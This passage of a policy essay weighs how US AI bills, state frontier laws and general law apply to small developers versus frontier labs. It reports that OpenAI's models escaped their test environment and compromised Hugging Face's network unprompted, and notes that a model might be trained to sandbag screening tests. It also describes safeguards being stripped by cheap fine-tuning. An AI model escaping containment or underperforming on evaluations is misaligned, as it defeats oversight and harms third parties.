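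A small developer's main difficulty would be knowing whether the bill applied to it. A new board at NIST would develop tests for deciding which capabilities count, but the bill sets no deadline for the tests, and the duty to provide access would apply even before they were ready. A startup with a good coding model would have to guess whether someone could turn it into a hacking tool. If it guessed wrong, it would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, and after that the fine would be at least $100,000 a day. By Engine's figures, one day's fine is nearly two months' budget for the average early-stage startup. The startup could contest the need to register its model, but that would take time and probably a lawyer. A threshold of 10^26 operations is cruder, but a startup can tell at once that its model falls below it.

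### What drug and aircraft regulators measure

The Food and Drug Administration asks for evidence about a particular drug for a particular use. A company usually tests the drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on a larger group of patients, and finally against a placebo or an existing treatment in trials that may involve thousands of people. The company says beforehand what it will measure, such as deaths within a year. The agency then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for those patients.

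The Federal Aviation Administration relies more on engineering. An airliner's wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophic combination of failures should happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts they have tested separately.

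Drug and aviation rules both support the argument that the maker's size should not decide the standard. The Food and Drug Administration can waive its fee for a small company's first application, but it still requires evidence that the drug is safe and effective. Aviation rules are lighter for a four-seat plane than for an airliner because fewer people can die in a crash, but a small manufacturer that built an airliner would have to meet the airliner's standard.

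AI tests are much better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling it out. A regulator has good reason to hold back a model that breaks into a well-defended test network, but when a model fails to break in, the testers may have used the wrong prompts or tools. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) points out that today's systems get their abilities from a combination of models, computing power and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Testing the model alone can therefore miss what the whole system can do, so ARI proposes that the government choose which developers to review rather than which models.

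Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If a regulator wanted 95 percent confidence that an agent disobeys its operator less than once in a million tasks, testers would need to run about three million tasks without a failure. Automated testing might make that feasible, but the result would hold only if the tasks resembled real use. Testers also have no list of a model's parts with known failure rates from which to calculate its overall risk. And as Ball and Ramakrishnan noted, researchers still disagree about how to measure deception.

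AI tests can justify blocking a model that has shown a dangerous ability, but they cannot yet show that a model is safe enough to certify. If Congress required a safety certificate with a level of confidence close to aviation's, no frontier model would pass. People who would welcome that result should argue for a pause, for reasons that have little to do with licensing.

A workable approval system would require less, perhaps a fixed set of tests and adequate safeguards against any dangers they revealed. Drug regulation is a precedent for starting with imperfect tests. The 1938 drug law required proof only of safety, and Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. But approval can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. This is a reason to be wary of leaving AI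 approvals to auditors chosen by developers. Under ARI's proposal, private verifiers could help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but only the government could decide whether a framework was good enough.

### Delay, discretion and speech

Waiting is harder on a small company than on its larger competitors. If Engine's average startup had to hold back its only product for 45 days, it would spend about $82,500 with nothing new to sell. Supporters can reply that much of this time could overlap with the developer's own testing, and that automatic approval would limit the wait. But it is still unclear how often a developer would have to go through the process, because developers revise models constantly and Warner's July bill does not say when a revised model counts as a new one.

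Officials might also abuse the power to stop a release. The Trump administration has already used a similar power. In June 2026 it effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a "de facto" licensing scheme. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging models were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had just finished its framework for voluntary reviews but had not disclosed its contents.

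Opponents of licensing can reasonably take this as a warning, but supporters think it shows why Congress should write the rules into law, since officials stop releases even without them. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days. Beier and MacCarthy add that Congress would also have to limit the export-control powers the administration used in June, or officials could use them to bypass the new law.

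The danger to speech depends on which risks the standards cover. ARI's list includes "harmful manipulation", such as foreign influence campaigns. An official applying that standard might have to decide whether a model was too persuasive about immigration or an election, and could favour models whose answers flattered the government. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. Beier and MacCarthy's shorter list largely avoids the problem, because testing whether a model can hack into a power station does not involve judging its answers about politics.

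Research is harder to protect. Cantwell's standards would cover open-source models, so a university might need outside tests before sharing one with other scientists. ARI would cover models used only internally, because a model can do damage before release. But a university laboratory would rarely spend enough on training to meet ARI's threshold.

### Who would do the testing

Audits can burden small firms beyond the fee. The trade group NetChoice told ArcaMax that the audit and data-sharing rules in an earlier House draft could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. Warner's July bill would at least subsidise use of its test site. The government would also need examiners, who are scarce because AI companies want to hire the same people. ARI suggests hiring them under a national laboratory's special pay rules. Its plan covers only a few developers, but ARI doubts that the government could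 examine them all continuously as their number grows.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers the FRONTIER Act's approach of licensing private verifiers and keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. Ball (2025) goes further in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposing voluntary certification that would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. That protection is worth a lot to Google but very little to a company that could not pay the damages anyway, so the small developers that supporters of universal standards worry about most would have little reason to join.

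Lighter duties for models that show no dangerous capabilities would address several of these objections. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year that might plausibly be dangerous. If a full examination took 300 working days of staff time, examining every model would require about 1,360 examiners. If one examiner instead spent a day screening each model, and only 20 models went on to the full examination, about 32 examiners could do all the work. The developers of the other 980 models would lose perhaps a week on each.

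The developer could not run the screening test itself, because it would benefit if its model did badly and might even train it to do so. An outside examiner with the weights could retrain the model slightly to see whether a hidden ability appeared, which is a good reason for Warner's bill to cover models that somebody could modify. But a day may not be long enough for this retraining, and a screen that missed a dangerous model would give its developer an official excuse for releasing it.

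Congress would still have to say which 1,000 models need screening. It could not choose them by their dangerous capabilities, because nobody would have tested the models yet. ARI wants the regulator to eventually replace its computing threshold with a definition based on capabilities, but only once someone has found one that works.

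## How far existing law reaches a model developer

While these bills are pending in Congress, small developers are subject mainly to general law, which officials also use against large developers. Miller (2026) reports in *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws* that state attorneys general are applying privacy and consumer protection law to AI incidents, and that the Trump administration is using export controls to pressure AI companies.

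These laws differ a good deal in whom they bind and when they start to matter.

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Nearly all businesses | Once a practice is likely to mislead or injure consumers |
| Negligence and product liability | Anyone who carelessly injures others; makers and sellers of defective products | After an injury |
| Copyright | Anyone who copies protected work | From the first copy, often before a model exists |
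| Privacy | Varies by statute | From the moment a company collects the data |
| Anti-discrimination | Employers, lenders and landlords, and sometimes their suppliers | After a biased decision |
| Export controls | Anyone who transfers controlled technology to foreigners | Before the transfer |

### Unfair and deceptive practices

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. The agency can therefore act before an injury occurs.

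Deception is usually easier to prove, and the FTC has used it against very small companies. DoNotPay, a startup, sold what it called a robot lawyer without testing whether it worked as well as a human one. It agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC finalised the order in February 2025. The case depended on the company's advertising, so a startup that promised less would have been safer even if its product was poor.

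The FTC has been less consistent about tools that customers might misuse. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI could write product reviews full of details that the user had never supplied. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set aside the resulting order. A developer can't be sure from one administration to the next whether the FTC will hold it responsible for a tool's potential for misuse.

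The biggest test so far is an FTC investigation that began in the summer of 2026. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies.

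The subpoenas show that a consumer agency can demand a developer's internal safety records without any AI statute. Anthropic warned that the investigation could also bring significant costs and changes to model design.

But the FTC has to connect what it finds to a misleading claim or an injury to consumers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the immediate victim was another company, and no customer was using the models. The FTC might argue that OpenAI had misled its customers about how safely it tests models, or that the attack put the data of Hugging Face's users at risk. Either argument could work, but both would be unusual. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It first obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company violates that order.

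### Negligence and defective products

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. In a product liability case she has to prove a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, although many states judge designs by a test close to negligence.

van der Merwe and colleagues describe three situations in which a developer could plausibly be liable under current law. Researchers might ask a model to write a computer worm during a test, and the worm might escape. A user might tell a model to make money, and it might hack into bank accounts. Or a criminal might build a worm with a model that the developer released without checking it for misuse.

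A victim's lawsuit against a developer is hardest to win when a criminal misused the model, because courts often excuse a defendant when a third party caused the harm in an unforeseeable way. AI companies have published so many warnings about misuse that they would struggle to say they did not foresee it. Even so, some courts have protected gun manufacturers from lawsuits over foreseeable shootings, partly because the courts thought such liability would be bad for society. States differ on this and may well differ on AI.

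In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida took a different view in a case against Character.AI, a startup that offers chatbots with invented personalities. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that he had become dependent on one of the chatbots and that the company had not designed the app to protect children. The judge let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas a chatbot expressed.

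The judge also let Garcia proceed against Google, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product. That matters to any company whose model is built into someone else's app. But Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury or appeals court tested the ruling, and other judges can disagree with it.

The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. That December, the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. The estate must show that a developer owes a duty to someone who was not its customer. Both cases were pending in early 2026.

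Families in cases like these have a great advantage because they know which chatbot was involved and can often read what it wrote. A hospital hacked by an unknown attacker using an unknown model has no such information. Negligence law also does much less for people who lose only money. If a runaway agent shut down a cloud company for a week, a shop that lost $100,000 in online sales would often recover nothing, because courts rarely make defendants compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

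### Section 230

A developer might try to end such a lawsuit early with Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. A company loses this protection for information it helped create.

How this applies to a chatbot is unclear. If a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for an innocent dentist, nobody else provided that information, so the developer has a weak claim to immunity. If it quotes a newspaper word for word and links to the article, it is acting much more like a search engine. Many answers fall between these two. A summary that drops the word "allegedly" from a newspaper's sentence contains somebody else's information, but the chatbot has caused the harm by turning an allegation into a statement of fact.

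Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Neither view binds a court. In Florida, Character.AI avoided the question of whether Section 230 applies by relying on the First Amendment. A family can sometimes avoid it too by suing over a design choice, such as missing age checks, because that claim does not depend on who wrote a particular sentence.

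Immunity matters more to startups than to large developers. A company with immunity can get a case dismissed before lawyers exchange documents and question witnesses, which account for much of the expense of a lawsuit. Without it, a startup might have to settle even a case it would eventually win.

### Copyright

Copyright applies to training more directly than any other general law. A company that copies a protected work without permission infringes copyright unless the copying is fair use. Courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the company copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

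In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The judge gave the settlement preliminary approval that September. The settlement covers only past conduct, so authors can still sue over later training.

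Two days after that ruling, another judge in the same court found for Meta in a similar case but said that training without permission would often be illegal, because AI could flood the market with competing books. Meta won largely because the writers suing it had brought too little evidence of this.

Infringement can be ruinous for a startup, because a copyright owner can normally claim at least $750 for each registered work without proving any loss. A startup that trained on 10,000 pirated books could owe $7.5 million, more than Engine's average early-stage firm would spend in ten years. Litigation can also close a company before a court rules. Ross Intelligence, which trained a legal search tool on material derived from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, shut down in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. A judge rejected its fair use defence four years later, and it appealed.

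Copyright law protects authors, but it doesn't make a model safer. A company could license every page it trains on and still produce a model that helps somebody build a weapon.

### Privacy and discrimination

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so a developer's duties depend on the kind of data and where the people it describes live. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect scans of people's faces, and lets residents sue for $1,000 or more each. Clearview AI, which built a face recognition system from photographs on the internet, could not afford to pay everyone who might have claimed. It instead gave them a 23 percent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, in a settlement that a judge approved in March 2025. The amount they receive therefore depends on Clearview's value.

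Regulators can also make a company delete a model. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage startup, settled FTC charges that it had misled users about face recognition and about keeping the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete the algorithms it had developed with users' photos. For a small developer, losing its only model could be worse than a fine.

Anti-discrimination law generally depends on a decision about a person. An employer can break it without meaning to if a hiring method screens out a protected group at a higher rate and the employer cannot justify the method. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that use Workday's hiring software, sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had let its software reject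 applicants. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

This reasoning applies to the startup that sells a hiring tool. It would be much harder to apply to the company that trained the tool's underlying model, since no employer asked that company to select job candidates.

### A 20-person company that gives health advice

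Suppose a company of 20 people downloads a free model, fine-tunes it on medical textbooks and patients' messages, and sells an app that answers questions about symptoms.

To train on the textbooks, the company needs either permission to copy them or a good fair use argument. Its duties over the messages depend on their source. If a clinic supplied them, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, would normally require the patients' permission or the removal of identifying details. If people typed them into the company's own app, HIPAA usually would not apply, but Washington State's My Health My Data Act would still protect the state's residents and let them sue, whatever the company's size.

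When a company sells a health app, the Food and Drug Administration can act before anyone is harmed. The agency generally treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. An app that tells a woman her rash is probably shingles may need the agency's permission before sale, while one that suggests a bedtime routine does not. The Federal Trade Commission would also expect good evidence for a claim that an app is as accurate as a doctor.

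Mental health chatbots are a particular concern for regulators. The law firm Skadden notes that an FDA committee has begun to discuss therapy chatbots, and that the Texas attorney general opened an investigation in August 2025 into deceptive mental health chatbots aimed at children.

The original model's developer probably has none of these duties when the app is sold, because it never offered the model for medical use. A small company selling a health app may therefore face stricter rules before launch than the much larger company whose model provides most of the app's functions.

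Suppose the app now tells a man with chest pain that he has indigestion, and he dies of a heart attack.

- His family can sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product.
- If a clinic gave him the app, they can sue the clinic too, and the clinic may be able to recover its losses from the company under their contract.
- They can try to sue the original developer, but they would probably have to show that the model was already defective when the developer released it, or that the developer helped to build the app.
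- The company would have little chance of recovering anything from that developer, because licences for free models usually disclaim all warranties.
- The FTC or a state attorney general can act if the company exaggerated the app's accuracy.

The family's case against the company could fail. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The company would compare its app to the book. The family would reply that the app, unlike a book, prompts a user for his symptoms and tailors its answer to him.

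The family would also have to prove causation. If prompt treatment saves 40 percent of patients in his condition, he would probably have died even with it, and under the traditional rule the family would lose. Some states would let them recover damages for his lost chance of survival. Even if they won, a company of this size might be unable to pay.

General law covers this company fairly thoroughly, which supports Perault's case for regulating use. Probably no duty in California's frontier law would have done more to help the man with chest pain than the FDA's rules on medical devices.

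### What general law leaves open

The health app's maker has customers and makes claims about the app, and the app injures a man whose family knows which product he used. General law covers much less when these facts are missing.

When a developer uses a model only inside the company, there are no buyers to mislead, and consumer protection agencies are unlikely to hear of it. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that such a model can still do damage. According to the August letter from five members of the U.S. Senate (2026), OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face's network without being told to. Hugging Face could sue for negligence. Federal hacking law is harder to apply because it punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission, and OpenAI's engineers apparently did not intend the attack. Bonta's lawsuit may show whether a company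 breaks the law merely by testing such models without adequate safeguards.

If the models had escaped and done no damage, nobody would have had an injury to sue over, and no general law would clearly have required OpenAI to report the escape. Publicly traded companies must tell investors about a material breach of their own systems, usually within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule would not help much with a privately held laboratory, or with a breach caused by a model breaking out rather than an intruder breaking in.

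Existing law also covers model weights poorly. Trade secret law lets a developer sue a thief but does not require the developer to protect the weights for the public's sake. State data breach laws require companies to tell people when hackers take their personal information, but weights are not personal information in the ordinary sense. Someone injured by a criminal using a stolen model could argue that the developer had guarded it carelessly, but she would have to find out about the theft and connect the stolen model to her injury.

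Often nobody can make that connection, especially when thousands of people have downloaded a model. Courts have occasionally relaxed the usual rule. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let a woman with cancer sue the makers of a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she could not identify the manufacturer, and made each company liable in proportion to its share of the market. This approach worked because the companies had all sold the same drug. AI models differ from one another, and a freely downloadable one may have no measurable market share.

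Finally, general law does not place developers under an ongoing duty to tell the government what their models can do. The FTC can order companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect them of wrongdoing, but officials have to know what to ask. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to describe how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. President Biden went further in 2023 with an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

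Judges could narrow some of these gaps, for example by ruling that reasonable care requires a developer to secure its model weights. They could not create a system for reporting near misses, because a court needs an injured plaintiff. Without such reports, it is harder to find out how serious the dangers are, though a defender of existing law can correctly reply that the reports are only worth having if the dangers are serious.

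### Broad powers made for other ends

Officials who fear a model that has not yet hurt anyone may turn to laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock et al. (2024) ranked the federal powers that officials might use and put the Defense Production Act and export controls near the top. They also thought that thorough oversight would almost certainly require new legislation. In 2026 the administration threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and used export controls.

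Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreigner inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

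The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's account that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make the model usable as a cyberweapon. Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

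The legal basis for treating access to Fable as an export was also doubtful. Someone who uses Fable over the internet receives answers to questions, but never the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to call this a release of technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. It warns that the department's reasoning could extend to any company selling AI services online, particularly tools that look for software vulnerabilities, which many small security firms sell.

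Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that downloadable models have so far escaped these controls because nobody can contain them after publication. A Canadian could legally download a model that nobody could switch off, even though the order stopped them from using one that Anthropic could monitor and switch off.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, after negotiating privately with Anthropic.

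The Pentagon already had a separate dispute with Anthropic over a contract. It wanted to be able to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic accepted most uses but refused lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk or compel its services under the Defense Production Act. In March, he made the designation under two statutes meant to keep saboteurs and spies out of military systems. The designation under each statute led to a separate court case.

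On August 27, federal judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under the first statute. She found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair hearing. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that, days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

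On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, which covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, with or without bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that the majority's reading covered a supplier that openly enforced its contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

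The second designation therefore stands for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear it, since the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, a startup that builds on Claude and sells to the Pentagon has to use another model for that work.

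Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the designation, arguing that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The Pentagon can reasonably refuse to buy on those terms. The judge agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but held that it could not punish one for its opinions.

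Rozenshtein and the five senators conclude that Congress should write a proper framework for restricting frontier models. The export order is good evidence for this, because officials were worried about what a model could do, had no statute that dealt with it, and stretched one that dealt with something else. The supply-chain case is much weaker evidence, because the dispute was over military contract terms, which a law on safety plans and audits would not have settled.

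Neither episode shows that negligence or consumer protection law has failed. The Cato Institute called the Pentagon's threat an overstep, which is consistent with its argument for rules that apply to everyone. But it still needs to explain what an official should do on learning that a model can break into hospitals' computer systems but has not yet done so. No one could sue over that model, and the FTC would have little to charge its developer with unless the developer had misled somebody.

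## Whether legal thresholds can separate startups from frontier developers

A special regime could set out what officials should do about a model that can hack into hospitals' computer systems, but only if the law covers the model's developer. Legislators decide which companies to cover based on how much computing a model took to train, how much the company earns and how much it spends on AI. They use these measures as rough proxies for whether a company could cause a catastrophe and whether it can afford precautions.

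### The figures

New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds as California. A frontier developer is one that exceeds 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's definitions almost word for word, but exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028.

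The $500 million figure was a political compromise. SB 53 originally set the threshold at $100 million, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the increase among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. A laboratory with $300 million in sales would have counted as a large developer under the earlier draft but does not under the final law.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, also starts at 10^26 operations. To enter a higher tier, a company must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. Over 36 months, the large tier requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and the very large tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Trahan's revised version may change these figures.

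Five invented companies show how the thresholds work. The money figures cover the past 36 months.

| Company | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (July version) |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe app that runs on another company's model | Outside | Outside |
| A legal-software firm that fine-tunes a downloadable model of 3 × 10^26 operations | Probably outside, but the wording is unclear | Unclear; lowest tier at most |
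| A translation company that trains its own model with 10^24 operations | Outside | Outside |
| A laboratory with no revenue, $2 billion in AI spending and a model of 2 × 10^26 operations | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Lowest tier |
| A laboratory with $8 billion in revenue, $15 billion in AI spending and a model above 10^26 operations | Large frontier developer, unless its sales have collapsed | Highest tier |

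The thresholds work well for three of the five companies. The recipe app company trains no models, and the translation company would have to use a hundred times as much computing power before any of these laws applied to it. The laboratory with $8 billion in revenue is the kind of company legislators had in mind. The thresholds work much less well for the laboratory without sales and the legal-software firm.

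### A laboratory with $2 billion and no customers

The laboratory without sales has trained a model at twice the computing threshold and spent twice the federal minimum for a large developer. It is not in any higher tier because each one requires revenue. State law would require it to publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents, but not to publish a safety framework. In the Assembly version of New York's amended text, these duties carry no civil penalty for the laboratory, because the attorney general can seek one only from a large frontier developer.

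The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the government fine any frontier developer, including this laboratory. It would also require the laboratory to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk, but only those it conducted under a safety framework. Since the bill does not require developers in the lowest tier to have a framework, the laboratory might have nothing to publish.

One such company is Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without a product to sell. Outsiders could not tell from the fundraising whether it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

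A revenue threshold can miss developers that have few sales but can afford to comply and have models capable of harm. Legislators had sensible reasons for considering revenue, since a company with large sales can afford lawyers and probably has many users whom a faulty model could hurt. But a laboratory that has spent $2 billion can afford lawyers too, and a $1 million audit would cost it 0.05 percent of that sum. A model can also do damage before anyone buys it, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face during testing.

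Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue condition from the large tier. This would add only companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Engine's average early-stage startup spends $55,000 a month and would need about 1,500 years to spend $1 billion. The revenue condition therefore adds almost no protection for ordinary startups, which the other two conditions already exclude, and mainly exempts rich laboratories that have not started selling.

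Revenue thresholds also lag behind a company's growth. Suppose a laboratory launches its first product on February 1, 2027, and earns $900 million by the end of December. Under California's rule, it becomes a large developer on January 1, 2028, eleven months after the launch. Under the FRONTIER Act, the calculation is repeated on the first day of each month, so with steady sales and enough spending the laboratory would enter the large tier on March 1. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, assuming the Act had been in force for long enough.

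### How spending can mislead

A spending threshold would cover the laboratory without sales more reliably, but the result depends on the period over which spending is measured. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording sets the threshold at $1 billion in a single calendar year. If the laboratory spread its $2 billion evenly over three years, it would spend about $667 million a year and fall below the threshold. If it spent $1.2 billion of it last year, it would qualify. Americans for Responsible Innovation's lower threshold of $100 million a year on training would probably cover the laboratory in either case.

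Whether a company meets the threshold also depends on what counts as spending. The U.S. House text counts a company's spending on security and evaluation as well as training. A laboratory that spent $950 million on training and $60 million on safety tests would meet the $1 billion condition, while one that skipped the tests would not. Few companies will be that close to the line, but Congress could easily leave safety work out of the total. The bill also counts only amounts that a company has "paid or incurred," so a laboratory that trained its model on computers lent by an investor might argue that it had spent nothing on them.

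A large company could try to stay below a money threshold by putting its laboratory in a separate subsidiary. The state laws prevent this by combining the revenue of companies under common control. The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates together, but it defines them as companies linked "through an intermediary." Read literally, that definition might miss a parent that owns the laboratory directly, which is surely a drafting mistake.

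Spending has a more basic weakness as a way to identify companies trying to build the most capable models, because it will miss a company that finds a much cheaper way to build one. Ball and Ramakrishnan can accept some misses because they mainly want government to learn what is happening at the frontier. Misses would be harder to accept if the goal were to stop every dangerous model.

### The firm that fine-tunes a frontier model

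The legal-software firm might use 10^22 operations to fine-tune a downloadable model that took 3 × 10^26 to train. California counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model would be a frontier model, but the firm would not necessarily be a frontier developer.

The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power to train the model, according to the California Department of Technology, which must review these definitions every year. The firm has used a ten-thousandth of that amount, so the law probably doesn't apply to it. But under the statute, the amount includes the original training run, so a regulator could argue that the firm has to add the first developer's computing to its own.

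The FRONTIER Act is less clear, because it omits the phrase about what the person has used. It covers a company that has trained a frontier model with enough computing power, and lawyers could disagree about whether fine-tuning counts as training. If it does, a small firm that fine-tunes such a model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours.

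The firm might not know that it had a problem, because the maker of a downloadable model may not have published how much computing it used, and a customer can only estimate it. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text, and then by six. By this rule, a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The estimate is harder to make if the developer used only part of the model for each token or did a lot of extra training afterwards.

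The department took comments on the three definitions until June 1, 2026, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets a January 1, 2027, deadline for the department's first recommendations. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether a company can determine its status before it trains or releases a model, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can verify that status. The current wording meets all three criteria poorly for a company that fine-tunes models. A rule that counted only the computing a company uses itself would do much better. SB 1047 had a comparable rule that exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a covered model.

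But a clear exemption would be risky, because a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model much more dangerous. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke down the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. No threshold based on added computing would cover such a small amount of fine-tuning. A rule that applied to everyone who fine-tunes a frontier model would cover it, but would also cover a great many firms that only want better contracts or customer-service replies. It would make more sense to prohibit removing safeguards for a harmful purpose, which is the kind of rule about conduct that Perault favours.

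### What training compute fails to measure

Most supporters of SB 1047 described 10^26 operations as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above that line to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. They accept the law's constant use of proxies but object to this one because developers have found other ways to make models more capable.

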